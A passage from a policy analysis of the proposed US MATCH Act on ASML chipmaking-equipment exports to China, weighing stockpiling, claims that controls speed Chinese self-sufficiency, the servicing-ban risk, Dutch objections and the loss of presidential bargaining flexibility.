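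The warning period would give Chinese fabs time to prepare, as they have done before. China's share of ASML's equipment sales rose from about 15 per cent in 2022 to 40 per cent in 2024, according to Hindustan Times. Lind and Mastanduno say that Chinese companies stockpiled DUV machines because Washington announced its restrictions before its partners announced theirs. Another eight months would let the fabs buy more machines and spare parts, unless the Dutch and Japanese governments acted sooner.

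ASML says the bill would make China develop its own machines faster. Its chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, compared China to someone left in a desert without food, and asked, "how long does it take you to make your own garden?" (Global Times' *ASML chief warns tighter China restrictions would speed rival tools*). ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, made the same argument in October. Rohmund, of ASML's supplier Zeiss, also thinks the restrictions accelerate Chinese innovation, according to Kyriasoglou and Engle.

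All three men work for companies that would lose sales. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) puts ASML's possible losses at up to $9 billion. An analyst cited in Global Times expected sales to fall by only a single-digit percentage, and another thought ASML could sell more elsewhere. The executives may still be right, but they haven't said how many years sooner China would have its machines. Rohmund himself estimates that a Chinese EUV machine is about 15 years away, which suggests that the ban on EUV sales hasn't made replacement quick, even if it has accelerated China's work.

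Some evidence points to faster replacement of other equipment. The broker Bernstein estimates that Chinese suppliers' share of chipmaking-tool sales in China rose from less than a tenth in 2021 to more than a quarter in 2026, and other counts are higher. But the controls did not cause all of this growth, because Beijing was already funding the industry and has since required fabs to buy domestic equipment. Nobody knows how much the share would have grown without the controls.

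The servicing ban could help China more directly. @lithos_graphein told Hindustan Times that if ASML had to stop servicing its machines, the machines would probably pass to Aishengna, the Chinese company starting to make immersion machines. Aishengna could hire ASML's local staff, take machines apart and study their data. Old machines and service engineers wouldn't be enough for Aishengna to start volume production, but they could help with problems it is trying to solve now. The risk therefore seems greater for immersion machines than it was for EUV machines, which ASML never sold to China.

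The bill has also caused the kind of dispute that CoCom's history would suggest. *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Dutch foreign ministry called rules that reach beyond American borders "unacceptable between partners". The Dutch foreign minister said during a visit to Beijing that his government was trying to stop the bill from passing. The Netherlands has given in to American pressure before and might do so again, but each dispute makes future cooperation less certain.

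Restricting China's access to DUV machines would also hurt other industries. China makes about two-thirds of the world's 28 nm chips, which carmakers and electronics companies use in large numbers, and it needs the machines to expand production.

The MATCH Act would also make the controls less useful for bargaining. ChinaTalk notes that a president can currently relax them without Congress, but could not if they became law. This would help if the aim is to slow China, because Chinese companies could no longer hope that the next summit would restore their supplies. But a president could no longer offer to relax the controls in return for a concession from Beijing without first getting Congress to change the law.
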